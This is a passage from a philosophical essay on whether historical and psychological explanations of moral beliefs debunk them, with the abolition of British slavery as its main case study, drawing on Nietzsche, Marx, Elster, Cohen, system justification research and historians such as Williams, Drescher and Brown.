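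The historian Ian Morris built a general theory on a similar sequence in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that how a society obtains energy determines which forms of organisation work best, and that those forms favour certain values. By his estimates, foragers obtained roughly 5,000 to 10,000 kilocalories per person per day, counting fuel and materials as well as food. Farmers obtained up to about 30,000, and Americans around the year 2000 about 230,000. Foragers lived in small mobile bands and tended to value equality. Farming societies needed many people to do hard manual work under direction, and most of their members came to see hierarchy, including men's authority over women, as natural and right. Industrial societies do better with educated, mobile workers and large markets, and their members tend to favour equality again and to tolerate much less violence.

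Morris's theory would answer one of Huemer's objections to cultural explanations. Huemer allows that slavery might have declined because it suited farming better than industry, but thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate economic changes also favoured votes for women, democracy and the end of torture. Morris avoids this coincidence by tracing all these changes to the same source.

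Morris's critics, several of whom replied in the same book, doubted that energy and values are so closely linked. The classicist Richard Seaford attacked his slogan that each age gets the thought it needs. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people have actually held from those they ought to hold, and Morris's evidence concerns only the values people have held. Some societies also fit his theory poorly. Ancient Athens depended on farming, yet its male citizens governed themselves as equals, although they kept slaves. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union ran on coal and oil but were dictatorships. At most, then, a society's source of energy makes some values easier to sustain than others. It also changes too slowly to explain why American approval of interracial marriage rose from 48 to 64 per cent between two polls in the 1990s.

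In *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019), Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues offered another cultural explanation. They argued that the medieval Western Church accidentally made Europeans more individualistic by forbidding marriage between cousins. At its strictest, the ban extended to sixth cousins. Clans had kept themselves together through such marriages, so the ban weakened them and left people more dependent on strangers. The researchers expected people whose ancestors had lived longer under the Church to be more individualistic, less conformist, and more trusting and fair towards people outside their families.

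They tested this by comparing 24 psychological measures with estimates of how long each population had lived under the Church and how strong its kinship ties had been. The expected pattern appeared across countries, across regions within Europe, and among individuals from different cultural backgrounds. The comparisons within Europe are especially useful because neighbouring regions often share laws and have similar economies.

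But the Church did not choose at random where to enforce its rules, so regions that it influenced for longer may have differed in other ways from the start. Neighbouring populations also share so much history that a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases would. Individualism is also not the same as a belief in equality. Europeans whose clans had broken up centuries earlier ran the Atlantic slave trade. If the explanation is correct, it may help explain the appeal of individual rights in Europe, but it does not explain why Europeans denied those rights to Africans for so long and then changed their minds.

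### Why evolution is not enough

Street holds a broad version of the adaptive link account, on which natural selection explains only basic tendencies, such as sympathy, gratitude and favouritism towards one's own group. She thinks selection also made people extremely flexible in what they value, so she can easily accept that moral beliefs sometimes change fast. The speed of recent change rules out the narrow version, on which selection explains specific moral judgements, such as the judgement that black and white people may marry.

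However, the broad version achieves this by leaving the change itself unexplained. An American who condemned interracial marriage in 1958 and a granddaughter who approves of it today have inherited much the same tendencies. Those tendencies help explain why both care about marriage, family and group membership, but they cannot explain why the two disagree. Citing them would be like citing the oxygen in the air to explain why one house on a street burned down. Buchanan and Powell likewise argue that the standard evolutionary explanation of morality cannot account for the strongly inclusive parts of modern moral thinking, so they add an account of how people respond to their surroundings.

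Hopster thinks realists can exploit this gap. If evolved tendencies do not explain why people came to believe that everyone deserves respect, a realist can suggest that people grasped a moral truth. But that is also a historical claim, and Hopster advises debunkers to challenge it by arguing that the best historical explanations of our moral beliefs never need to mention moral truths.

For interracial marriage, the history would have to cover the Supreme Court's 1967 decision to legalise it throughout the United States and the thirty years that passed before most Americans approved of it. A debunker might cite changing laws, social pressure and growing familiarity with mixed couples. But people can also learn from familiarity that their beliefs about such couples were false, and the debunker would have to show that this was not what changed their minds.

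## Do moral beliefs serve power and psychological needs?

Inherited tendencies do not explain why one generation defended slavery and a later one condemned it. A debunker therefore needs causes that differ between groups and periods, and two nineteenth-century theories propose such causes. Nietzsche traced modern morality to the emotional needs of the powerless, while Marx and Engels held that the prevailing ideas of each period come from the interests of its ruling class.

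### Nietzsche's nobles and priests

In *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Nietzsche rejects an explanation of morality that he associates with "English psychologists" and the German philosopher Paul Rée. According to this explanation, people first praised unselfish acts because they benefited from them, then forgot this reason and came to think such acts good in themselves. Nietzsche objects that nobody could forget the reason, because people still benefit from unselfish acts every day. He also argues that aristocrats, rather than the people who benefited from unselfish acts, were the first to call anything "good", and that they used the word to describe themselves.

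For these nobles, "good" meant strong, truthful, happy and well born, and "bad" meant common. They looked down on the common man, often with some pity, but they did not think him wicked and otherwise gave him little thought. Their values met a fairly mild need to enjoy their own superiority and keep their distance from everyone else.

Some aristocracies had priests as well as warriors, and the two sometimes competed for power. The priests could not win a fight, and Nietzsche thinks their hatred grew because they could not act on it. He calls this *ressentiment*, a resentment that finds satisfaction in imaginary revenge. The priests took revenge by reversing the nobles' values, so that the poor, the weak and the suffering became good and the powerful became evil. Nietzsche attributes this "slave revolt" in morality to the Jews, and says that Christianity inherited it and then defeated the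 values of Rome.

For Nietzsche, "evil" and "bad" come from different ways of judging. A noble first calls himself good and calls others bad only as an afterthought, whereas a resentful man first calls his enemy evil and then concludes that he himself must be good because he is the opposite. Nietzsche compares the resentful man to a lamb that calls birds of prey evil and thinks that whoever is least like them is good, while the birds eat lambs without holding anything against them.

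The new values gave the weak a revenge they could not otherwise have had and made weakness look like an achievement. Someone too frightened to hit back could call himself patient or forgiving. But he deserves credit for his restraint only if he could have done otherwise, so Nietzsche thinks the weak needed to believe in a self that freely chooses how to act. He thinks there is no such self. People say that lightning flashes, as if the lightning were separate from the flash, and he thinks they make the same mistake when they imagine a strong man who could choose to be weak. Believers could also look forward to the Last Judgement. Nietzsche quotes Thomas Aquinas's remark that the blessed will watch the punishment of the damned and enjoy heaven more for it.

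### How much of this is history?

Nietzsche wanted readers to take his account as history. In the preface, he complains that Rée had read Darwin but did not know the record of how people had lived and judged. He says a genealogist should care about facts that can be documented. At the end of the first essay, he asks universities to offer prizes for work on the history of morals.

Nietzsche's own evidence comes mostly from the history of words. The German *schlecht* ("bad") is the same word as *schlicht* ("plain"). He says it once described the common man without condemning him, and took on its present meaning around the time of the Thirty Years' War. He finds similar histories in Greek and Latin. Some of his other suggestions are guesses, such as that *gut* ("good") comes from the name of the Goths, and he mixes them with speculation about blond conquerors and dark-haired natives.

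Good etymologies would show only that words for social rank often turned into words for character, as "noble" and "villain" did in English. Nietzsche's claim that priests invented the idea of evil out of hatred rests instead on his own psychological insight and a few vindictive Christian texts, such as the Book of Revelation and a passage in which Tertullian looks forward to seeing governors and philosophers burn.

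Nietzsche's order of events is also doubtful. If Cofnas is right about foragers, people were resisting domination and insisting on equal shares long before there were aristocrats to resent. Resentment might explain why Christianity attracted slaves, but it does not explain why powerful people such as Roman emperors adopted it. Christian societies also went on owning slaves for many centuries, so a slave revolt in morality two thousand years ago could not by itself explain why people turned against slavery when they did.

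### What the history is for

Readers disagree about what Nietzsche thought would follow if the story were true. In *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, Prescott-Couch (2023) rejects two debunking interpretations. On the first, Nietzsche shows that we can explain moral beliefs without mentioning moral facts, so we have no reason to think moral facts exist. On the second, he shows that moral beliefs came from an off-track process, since vengeful priests are not a reliable source of moral knowledge.

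Prescott-Couch objects that any natural explanation would serve the first argument equally well, including Rée's, which Nietzsche worked to reject. Both arguments also count against the morality of the masters as much as that of the slaves, though slave morality is Nietzsche's main target. The masters believed they really were superior because that belief flattered them. Nietzsche also can't easily use both arguments together, because a process can miss the moral truth only if there is one, and the first argument leaves us no reason to think there is.

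Prescott-Couch acknowledges that the second interpretation has one advantage, which is that it explains why the quarrel with Rée mattered. If acts are good because they benefit people, then people who praise what benefits them are fairly good judges of what is good, so a conventional moralist has no reason to worry about Rée's story. Nietzsche's story is more awkward for a Christian, who already believes that hatred distorts people's judgement.

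Prescott-Couch prefers to start from Nietzsche's stated aim of questioning "the value of these values". That means asking whether a morality makes the people who live by it healthier and stronger, or holds them back. But then it is hard to see why history matters, especially since Nietzsche thinks morality has changed a great deal. An employer who cares only about a candidate's present skills would learn little from her school reports, especially if she had changed much since then.

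Prescott-Couch offers several solutions without choosing between them. Sometimes the defenders of a morality appeal to its history themselves. If the Ten Commandments have authority because God gave them to Moses, a different account of their origin removes that authority, though there may be other reasons to obey them. History may also reveal motives that people still have but have learned to disguise, just as it is easier to see other people's faults than one's own. Or it may show that modern morality combines pieces of several older ones, which would explain why people feel torn between its demands and why philosophers cannot find principles that fit all of it.

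Queloz and Cueni (2019), in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, argue that Nietzsche attacked the idea that a shameful origin discredits a value. In an 1885 notebook, he wrote that finding out where our values came from is "in no way identical with a critique of them". In another note, he compared moral values to a regime that began in deceit and violence but is now valuable because it governs.

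Nietzsche also thought that everything people now admire has cruelty and bloodshed somewhere in its past. Anyone who believes that good things must have pure origins, and who is honest about history, will therefore conclude that nothing is good. Queloz and Cueni call this demand for purity the "ascetic conception of values". They think it survives in people who have stopped believing in God but still feel that real values would have to come from something higher than ordinary human life. On their reading, Nietzsche wants us to drop the demand, and he can then criticise particular values for the harm they do.

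This fits the notebooks well, and it is a good answer to anyone who argues that a value is worthless because its origins are ugly. But Kahane's debunking argument does not depend on ugly origins. A belief learned from a kind relative who was guessing is just as off track as one learned from a vengeful priest. Queloz and Cueni's version of Nietzsche also assumes that we should avoid nihilism no matter what. That may be a reason to hope that some of our values survive, but it is not evidence that any moral belief is true. The lack of evidence might not have bothered Nietzsche, who cared more about what moral beliefs do to people than about whether they are true, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether people discovered that slavery is wrong.

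### Marx and Engels on ruling ideas

In *The German Ideology* (1845–46), Marx and Engels claimed that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas". They reasoned that the class that owns the means of producing goods also controls the means of producing and spreading ideas, which today might include schools, newspapers and television. People without such means mostly absorb the ideas of people who have them.

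Marx and Engels thought moral beliefs could serve a ruling class without a conspiracy. They described a division of labour within the class, in which some members run things and others make a living by developing the class's illusions about itself. They also thought a class trying to take power has to present its interests as everyone's. By their account, ideas of honour and loyalty prevailed while aristocrats ruled, then gave way to ideas of freedom and equality when the owners of capital took over.

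Nietzsche thought the idea of equality suited slaves, but Marx and Engels thought it suited merchants and factory owners. Marx explained how in *Capital* (1867). A worker and an employer meet in the market as legal equals, and each is free to refuse the other's terms. If we look only at that exchange, wages seem to result from a fair bargain. But the worker owns nothing he can live on, so he has to accept somebody's terms, and in the factory he has to do as he is told. Belief in legal equality helps the employer by drawing attention to the bargain and away from the worker's need for a job and the employer's control over him.

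### When does a benefit explain a belief?

The fact that a belief benefits someone explains the belief only if the benefit helped to produce it or helps to keep it going. Philosophers call this a functional explanation, because it explains something by what it does. Finding someone who benefits is easy, but it doesn't establish such an explanation. Landlords benefit if their tenants think patience is a virtue, but the tenants may have learned this from their grandmothers, and they might go on thinking it if every landlord disappeared.

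Functional explanations can seem to put the effect before the cause. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen responded that a belief spreads because it was already true that the belief would benefit the ruling class if it spread. To support such an explanation, a historian would check whether beliefs generally spread when they would benefit the ruling class and fail to spread when they would not.

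The political theorist Jon Elster thought that Marxists were far too quick to use functional explanations, which explain a belief by its benefit to some group. He accepted such an explanation only where the benefit sustains the belief through a causal loop that passes through the group, without anyone planning it. He thought social scientists had hardly ever demonstrated such a loop. Biologists need not demonstrate one each time, because they know that natural selection generally makes useful traits more common. Elster saw no equally general mechanism in society.

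Cohen agreed that there must always be some mechanism but denied that we have to know what it is. He pointed out that naturalists before Darwin had good reason to think that animals have many of their features because the features are useful, although nobody could say how usefulness had produced them. Elster replied that a correlation can mislead if a third factor causes both things. For example, a long war might make people more obedient and also make their obedience more useful to generals. Obedience would then increase whenever it was useful, even though its usefulness didn't cause the increase.

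Cohen is probably right that a pattern could be enough in principle, but there are seldom enough independent historical cases to establish one. A debunker also has reason to want the mechanism because the epistemic premise depends on it. If a belief spread because people heard good arguments for it, it did not spread through an off-track process, even if it also made some people rich.

Cohen himself suggested one mechanism: thinkers may produce ideas fairly independently of what the powerful want, and society then filters them so that the convenient ones survive. For example, ten preachers might arrive in a district where slave-owning planters pay for the churches. Two of them condemn slavery. The planters dislike their sermons and stop paying them, so the two move away. After thirty years, every preacher in the district sincerely believes that God approves of slavery, and so do most of the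 people who grew up listening to them. The belief protects slavery, slavery enriches the planters, and the planters pay the preachers. This is the kind of loop that Elster asked for, and nobody had to lie or plan it. The process is also off track, because the planters would have kept the same eight preachers whether or not slavery was wrong.

Historians can check a story like this by looking at who paid the clergy and why some of them left, and by comparing districts where planters controlled the churches with districts where they did not.

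Elster described a different mechanism in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Oppressed people may likewise stop wanting what they cannot have. They resign themselves because it makes their own lives easier to bear. Their rulers also benefit, but that does not explain the resignation.

### Do people defend arrangements that harm them?

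Psychologists have tested a similar idea. In 1994 John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, which holds that people want to see their society as fair, as well as to think well of themselves and their group. *Revisiting the status-legitimacy hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research that followed. Most of it concerns a surprising result that Jost and three colleagues published in 2003, based on US national surveys. On several questions, lower-status people supported the existing system more than higher-status people did. For instance, poorer respondents were more likely than richer ones to think that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard.

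Jost and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who is doing badly under a system and cannot leave it can relieve this discomfort by deciding that the system is fair, while a rich person has no such discomfort to relieve.

Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested the 2003 result on a much larger scale. He used data on 151,794 respondents from two long-running American surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Surveys, and from the World Values Survey. If the 2003 result were general, people of low status should have seen their social systems as more legitimate than people of high status did. The average difference was usually close to zero or in the opposite direction. Brandt also checked whether the expected effect appeared in more unequal societies,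 or in societies with more civil liberties, as the dissonance explanation seemed to predict, and found weak evidence at best.

Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020) reports new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. Those who placed themselves higher in society tended to see the system as more legitimate.

There are exceptions, depending on what researchers measure. Yang and colleagues point out that in Brandt's own data, people with less education supported the system more, while people who thought of themselves as lower class supported it less. They suggest that education may teach people to be critical. They also describe a New Zealand study in which some disadvantaged ethnic groups thought ethnic relations were fairer than Europeans did, but did not think better of the political system as a whole. Another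 researcher looked for the same pattern with income and found that poorer people were more dissatisfied with the income gap. Other researchers have found that people who feel powerless are more inclined to regard authorities as legitimate, which might mean that the pattern depends on a lack of control rather than low status in general.

Jost has since said that system justification theory never claimed that the disadvantaged usually defend the system more than the advantaged do, though he and his colleagues presented this in 2003 as the strongest version of their hypothesis. Brandt's comparison does not refute the weaker claim that disadvantaged people defend the system to some extent, even against their own interests. Poor people may think their society is less fair than rich people do, but still think it is fairer than they would if they had no wish to believe in it.

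The weaker claim is also harder to test, because people may accept an arrangement for many other reasons, such as being misinformed, being afraid, or thinking it is fair. Agreeing with an ideal also doesn't always mean approving of the way things are. Someone who says that hard work should pay may be complaining that it doesn't. According to *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013), Americans of all statuses endorsed their system's ideals more to promote a better system than to defend the actual one.

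This research should also make us cautious about Nietzsche. Jost and Nietzsche both start with powerless people who need to feel better about their situation, but Jost thinks this need leads them to approve of the social order, while Nietzsche thinks it leads them to condemn the people at the top. Perhaps both happen. Nietzsche's slaves obey their masters because God commands it, while looking forward to seeing them punished. But if the same need could lead to either belief, it doesn't explain why people held one rather than the other, unless someone can say when it leads to each.

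### Do these explanations discredit equality too?

Slave-owners benefited from the belief that slavery was just, but slaves stood to benefit from the belief that it was unjust. If a belief were unjustified whenever it served the person who held it, both beliefs would be unjustified.

Queloz thinks the purpose an idea serves can also give people a reason to keep or abandon it. He imagines a young woman who concludes that the idea of chastity now serves mainly to help men control women. She may stop using the idea because she does not want to serve that purpose, even though nothing she has learned shows that her beliefs about who is chaste were false. A man who wants to control women could learn the same history and find the idea all the more useful. As Queloz puts it, "One person's genealogical debunking can be another's genealogical vindication." This explains why an egalitarian objects to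 ideas that serve the powerful and welcomes ideas that serve the weak. It does not show that she is right, because her different reactions come from what she already wants.

A debunker who cares about justification has to look at what causes a belief, and modern egalitarians are not obviously in a better position than the planters in that respect. Most of them learned that slavery is wrong rather than working it out for themselves. They grew up in countries whose governments officially endorse equal rights and run the schools, where a teacher who defended slavery would soon be fired. That is also a filter, and like the planters' filter, it would keep working whether or not the belief it protects were true. In both cases, justification depends on whether the filter is the whole explanation for the belief or people also have good reasons that would persuade them without it.

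The evidence does favour egalitarians on the factual claims that defenders of slavery often relied on, for example that slaves were contented or could not look after themselves. Both sides had a motive for what they believed about these claims, but slaves knew what their own lives were like, while slave-owners seldom had to find out whether the claims were true. Evidence cannot so easily settle whether a slave's suffering matters as much as a planter's. Each side had an interest in its own answer to that question, and pointing this out does not show which side was right.

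## What explains the abolition of slavery?

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to campaign against the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to free about 800,000 slaves, most of them in the Caribbean. The act granted £20 million in compensation to slave-owners and no money to the slaves. It also required most of the slaves to keep working for the same owners, largely without pay, until 1838.

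Historians disagree about why slavery was abolished. They mostly debate why Parliament acted, but a debunker needs to know why people believed that slavery was wrong. Something that helped pass the laws may have had no part in producing the belief.

### Did slavery stop paying?

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery helped pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution, but that the Caribbean colonies declined after the American Revolution. They grew more sugar than they could sell at a profit, and British buyers overpaid for it because import duties kept out cheaper foreign sugar. Manufacturers who had profited from the planters' business now wanted free trade. Williams gave humanitarians credit for leading the attack on slavery, but thought they won because economic interests had moved to their side.

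In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher replied to Williams that Britain had destroyed a thriving business. The Caribbean had a larger share of British overseas trade in the years just before 1807 than before the American Revolution. Williams had taken his evidence of decline mainly from a 1928 book, as Drescher (2011) notes in *Antislavery Debates*.

Some historians still defend Williams's economic explanation. David Ryden points to a glut of sugar shortly before Parliament banned the trade. But planters can have a few bad years while their business grows over several decades. Joseph Inikori, who also defends the economic explanation, emphasises that trade with slave economies was the most dynamic part of England's overseas trade until 1850. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he knew of no slave traders or slaveholding societies that had decided to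 stop. The planters' troubles may have weakened them in Parliament, but slavery was not dying out by itself.

Britain also went to great expense to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that its campaign against the Atlantic trade cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, including lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as naval patrols. The navy kept ships off West Africa even during the Crimean War. A study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. The legal scholar Jenny Martinez, writing in Boston Review, also rejects the idea that the trade ended on its own as industry grew.

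British planters, who could no longer import slaves, had a selfish reason to want their rivals in Cuba and Brazil to stop importing them too, but taxpayers and people who bought sugar had no such motive. British policy was also inconsistent. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the duties that favoured sugar from British colonies, which let in more slave-grown sugar while the navy was still chasing slave ships.

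Even if Williams were right, his explanation would do little to discredit the belief that slavery is wrong. He explains why people who already held the belief got their way, and an economic interest can help a true belief win votes as easily as a false one. To debunk the belief, he would have to show that manufacturers' profits also made people hold it. Drescher's evidence makes that harder to argue, but it doesn't show that the belief is true, since Crusaders also made large sacrifices for their beliefs. Kaufmann and Pape give much of the credit for abolition to Protestant dissenters who feared that their own nation was sinning, and whose votes mattered because Parliament was closely divided.

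### Why the campaign began in the 1780s

By the 1780s many people in Britain disapproved of slavery, but few had done anything about it. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, compares them to people today who think eating animals is cruel but do it anyway. He thinks people seldom act on their moral beliefs, so explaining why people disapproved of slavery does not explain why they campaigned against it.

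Brown's own explanation starts with the quarrel between Britain and its American colonies. Until then, almost everyone with power in the empire had benefited from slavery and kept quiet about it. The quarrel split this elite, and each side found it useful to accuse the other over slavery. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for owning slaves. The quarrel made slavery a political issue, although it freed no slaves at first.

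The people who then took up the cause had other purposes too. Quakers had owned slaves since they first settled in America. Brown says that when they began to give slavery up, they were trying to reinforce what made them different from their neighbours. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important person in the English movement, joined it in his twenties and hoped to make his name. Brown can think of only one abolitionist, the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet, to whom abolition mattered more than any other aim. Brown doesn't think that having other aims made the rest insincere.

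According to *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012), the idea that their own nation was complicit in slavery was crucial in getting ordinary Britons to sign petitions and stop buying slave-grown produce. This motive, which was narrower than compassion for all slaves, would help explain why they campaigned first against British slave ships rather than against slavery in, say, the Ottoman Empire.

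These motives mostly explain the timing. Someone who condemned slavery only to embarrass the Americans would have had no good reason to believe it was wrong, because the accusation would have embarrassed them just as much if that belief were false. But the accusation embarrassed them only because people already thought there was something wrong with slavery, and Brown's account of the quarrel does not explain why they thought so. He says that anyone who reflects on slavery can see that it is wrong, and he takes the many ancient and medieval defences of it as signs of unease. These defences are weak evidence, because they show that somebody had doubts, but not how many people did or what they doubted. Brown also says that people in the ancient Mediterranean, where almost anyone could become a slave, saw slavery as a misfortune, but people can dread a misfortune without thinking it unjust.

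He gives better evidence that people's reasons changed. An old argument from Roman law held that slaves were prisoners of a just war, whose captors had spared their lives when they could have killed them. In the mid-eighteenth century, people began to treat this as a convenient fiction, as it plainly was for a child whom traders had kidnapped to sell. The failure of one argument for slavery doesn't prove that slavery is wrong, but people who gave up the argument because its factual claims were false were responding to evidence.

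### What the slaves did

Slaves had always tried to free themselves, usually by running away and sometimes by revolting. In 1791 slaves in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolution that overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas. Revolts in the British colonies of Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 failed but increased the pressure for emancipation. Drescher notes that the leaders of these two revolts tried to limit violence and to negotiate, which strengthened the abolitionists in Britain. Historians were slow to give slaves much credit for abolition. Williams added his chapter on slaves late, and it was not central to his argument.

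The revolts could have influenced Britain in two ways, and only the second bears on whether slavery is wrong. First, they made slavery more dangerous and expensive to maintain, which gave Parliament a reason to end it even if it was just. Second, they were evidence against the claim that slaves were contented, since thousands of slaves in Jamaica had just risked death to be free. A Briton who changed her mind on hearing this had learned something relevant that she could not have learned if slaves had been contented. The revolts therefore give some support to the belief that slavery is wrong, but only for people who already think that what slaves want matters.

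### Did people need to see an alternative?

The philosopher Nigel Pleasants doubts that moral insight explains abolition. He points out that for most of history people accepted slavery as natural and necessary. He argues that moral objections could not take hold until people could see a workable alternative, which was wage labour. Someone who thinks nobody would grow food or build roads without slaves may pity the slaves but blame no one. Once she has seen hired workers do the same jobs, she can no longer excuse slavery as a necessity.

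This would help to explain why antislavery grew strong in Britain, where wage labour was widespread. However, the English had hired farm workers for centuries before 1787, so wage labour alone cannot explain why the campaign began when it did. It was also unclear whether wage labour would work on tropical plantations. Adam Smith claimed in 1776 that slaves' work was the most expensive of all, but Drescher has shown that many Europeans doubted that free workers would produce more than slaves on these plantations. Parliament freed the slaves without knowing whether anyone would stay to cut the cane, and Jamaica's sugar production fell sharply afterwards.

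If Pleasants is right, people had to see wage labour before they could come to believe that slavery was wrong, but seeing it was not evidence for that belief. A debunker might say that people condemn only what they can do without. But that gives reason to suspect the earlier belief that slavery was unavoidable, rather than the later belief that it was wrong. People who depended on slavery had a motive for thinking it unavoidable, and they lost that motive when the dependence ended. This discredits an old excuse for slavery, but leaves open whether the people who abandoned the excuse had good reasons for thinking slavery wrong.

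### Does the injustice of slavery explain anything?

None of these explanations is that people came to condemn slavery because it was wrong. Yet a historian might well write that "the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise", an example from *Moral Explanations*. If that sentence is literally true, moral facts have effects, which might include people's moral beliefs.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts don't help explain our moral beliefs. If you see hoodlums set fire to a cat and think it wrong, your upbringing and psychology are enough to explain why you think so. Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed, and one of his examples was slavery. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021), he thought North American slavery was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helped explain why strong opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth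 and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America.

Sturgeon proposed a test under which, if a fact is irrelevant to an explanation, whatever is being explained would have happened without it. Peped's *Summary* reports his view that the American antislavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad.

The historical claim is doubtful, because sugar plantations in Brazil and much of the Caribbean killed slaves faster than they could raise children, while the slave population of the United States grew. The test is also flawed, because imagining a less bad form of slavery means imagining fewer whippings or fewer families sold apart. Those differences might have slowed the abolition movement whether or not anything is really morally wrong.

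In *The arc of the moral universe*, the political philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997) argued that slavery was unjust because of what it did to slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity, and that these same effects helped to end it. On his account, slavery was hard to sustain because slaves fought back to get the things it denied them, and because other people came to oppose it on moral grounds.

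Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, objects that the slaves' interests are enough to explain abolition. Slaves resisted because slavery thwarted what they wanted, and we can say what people want without saying whether they ought to have it. Calling slavery unjust adds no further prediction. Leiter thinks the same of the end of segregation in America, which historians usually explain by black migration to northern cities, the anger of returning black soldiers and the Cold War competition for support in Africa and Asia. *Just No Damned Good* argues more generally that whatever a moral fact seems to explain, the non-moral facts it depends on explain equally well.

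The behavior of slave-owners supports Leiter's objection. Emancipation thwarted their interests too, and they resisted it for decades, so people evidently resist when they stand to lose something, whether or not the loss is unjust. Cohen could reply that slaves had far more at stake, but that is still a difference in interests.

Cohen's argument is stronger for people who were neither slaves nor owners. Many Britons had to choose whose interests to support, and chose the slaves'. Cohen says the injustice of slavery partly explains their moral convictions. Leiter calls this a fudge, because something can play a part in an explanation without belonging in the best one. It might be enough to say that people learned what slavery did to slaves and sympathised with them.

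A naturalist realist can accept that last explanation and say that it already includes the moral fact. A cook who says that the heat of the pan burned her hand is right, even though a physicist could explain the burn by the motion of molecules without mentioning heat, because the heat is that motion. Similarly, if the wrongness of slavery consists in what it does to people, then anyone who condemned slavery for that reason was responding to its wrongness. In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (2019), Andrés Luco uses a naturalist view to argue that moral facts are a plausible cause of changes such as abolition. On such a view, the mechanism isn't mysterious. Slavery harms people, they resist or testify, others learn of the harm and judge it more or less impartially, and some of them act to end it.

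Leiter replies that we should accept an identity like this only if it lets us explain more than we could before. Physicists accept that heat is molecular motion for that reason, and he doubts that moral identities offer the same benefit. One way to show that they do would be to show that unjust institutions generally tend to fail. Blake (2012), reviewing *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, thinks injustice is too resilient for that. He considers American economic inequality unjust, for example, and sees no sign that its injustice threatens its survival. He adds that after slavery ended, segregation brought back much of what had made it repugnant. Slavery also lasted for thousands of years, even though its injustice was supposed to weaken it.

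Luco's mechanism nevertheless gives naturalists a believable account of how the wrongness of slavery led people to believe it was wrong, which debunkers say realists lack. The mechanism supports that belief only if wrongness consists in such harms to everyone alike, and a planter could deny this while accepting the whole history. It also doesn't help non-naturalists, because on their view moral facts don't cause anything.

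### Power and bias

Elizabeth Anderson tries to explain what was wrong with the planter's judgement without first assuming that slavery is wrong. In her 2014 lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, which uses British abolition as its case study, she argues that power distorts moral thinking because people who can make others obey seldom have to answer those people's complaints and easily mistake what they want for what is right.

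Anderson doesn't think argument alone could correct this. White abolitionists in America appealed to the Golden Rule and asked slave-owners to imagine themselves as slaves. An owner could answer that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master. Both sides also accepted much the same Bible, and many of them shared racist assumptions, so making their beliefs consistent did not clearly favour abolition. In her view, people made a difference by challenging the powerful in ways they could not ignore. Slaves resisted, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano published accounts of their lives. In 1833 more than a million Britons signed petitions. Emancipation then tested some of the owners' predictions, and the massacre of white colonists that many had feared did not happen.

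The best argument that the history of abolition supports the belief that slavery is wrong rests on the conditions under which people judged it. We can distrust a judge who owns shares in one of the companies before him without deciding which company should win. Likewise, we can distrust the planters' view of slavery without first deciding whether slavery is wrong, because they profited from it and did not have to listen to the slaves. If most people who judged slavery under better conditions came to condemn it, that counts in favour of their conclusion.

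However, this bias also affected the abolitionists' own judgement. Brown says that they hardly ever asked slaves what they wanted, that nearly all of them expected freed slaves to keep working, and that almost every European still believed in racial inferiority. Anderson's explanation also fits some other reforms poorly. Parliament limited children's working hours in textile mills in the same year that it voted to free the slaves, though the children had not revolted.

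### Could abolition have failed?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill drew on Brown's research to argue that abolition was not inevitable and that slavery might have survived into the present. Many reviewers found this hard to believe. Brown agrees that abolition was not inevitable, and he told Wiblin that the nineteenth-century changes were "very unlikely", given how valuable slavery was. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he makes the weaker claim that today's consensus was not bound to come about and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He also admits that nobody can prove such a claim.

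Brown's argument rests mainly on Britain's influence. After defeating Napoleon, Britain used diplomacy and its navy to make other countries give up the slave trade. Brown overstates this influence when he says that no country abolished slavery without either British pressure or the British example, since the slaves of Saint-Domingue won their own freedom and revolutionary France abolished slavery throughout its colonies in 1794. But Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, which lends some support to Brown's larger point that abolition could be reversed and might not have spread so far if a different country had become the leading naval power.

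The laws against slavery were probably more contingent than the belief that it was wrong. On Brown's account, disapproval of slavery was common in Britain before any movement against it began, and could have stayed common for another century while the slave trade continued. The contingency of abolition does not affect the evidence Clarkson had collected about the slave ships, but it does weaken the argument that slavery must be wrong because nearly every country has now rejected it, since many of those countries did not reach that conclusion independently.

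## When does a belief's origin undermine it?

Ruth lives in England today and thinks slavery is wrong. She reads about the period before the abolition movement and realises that if she had grown up in 1700, she would probably have accepted slavery, like most people around her. Should this make her less sure that slavery is wrong?

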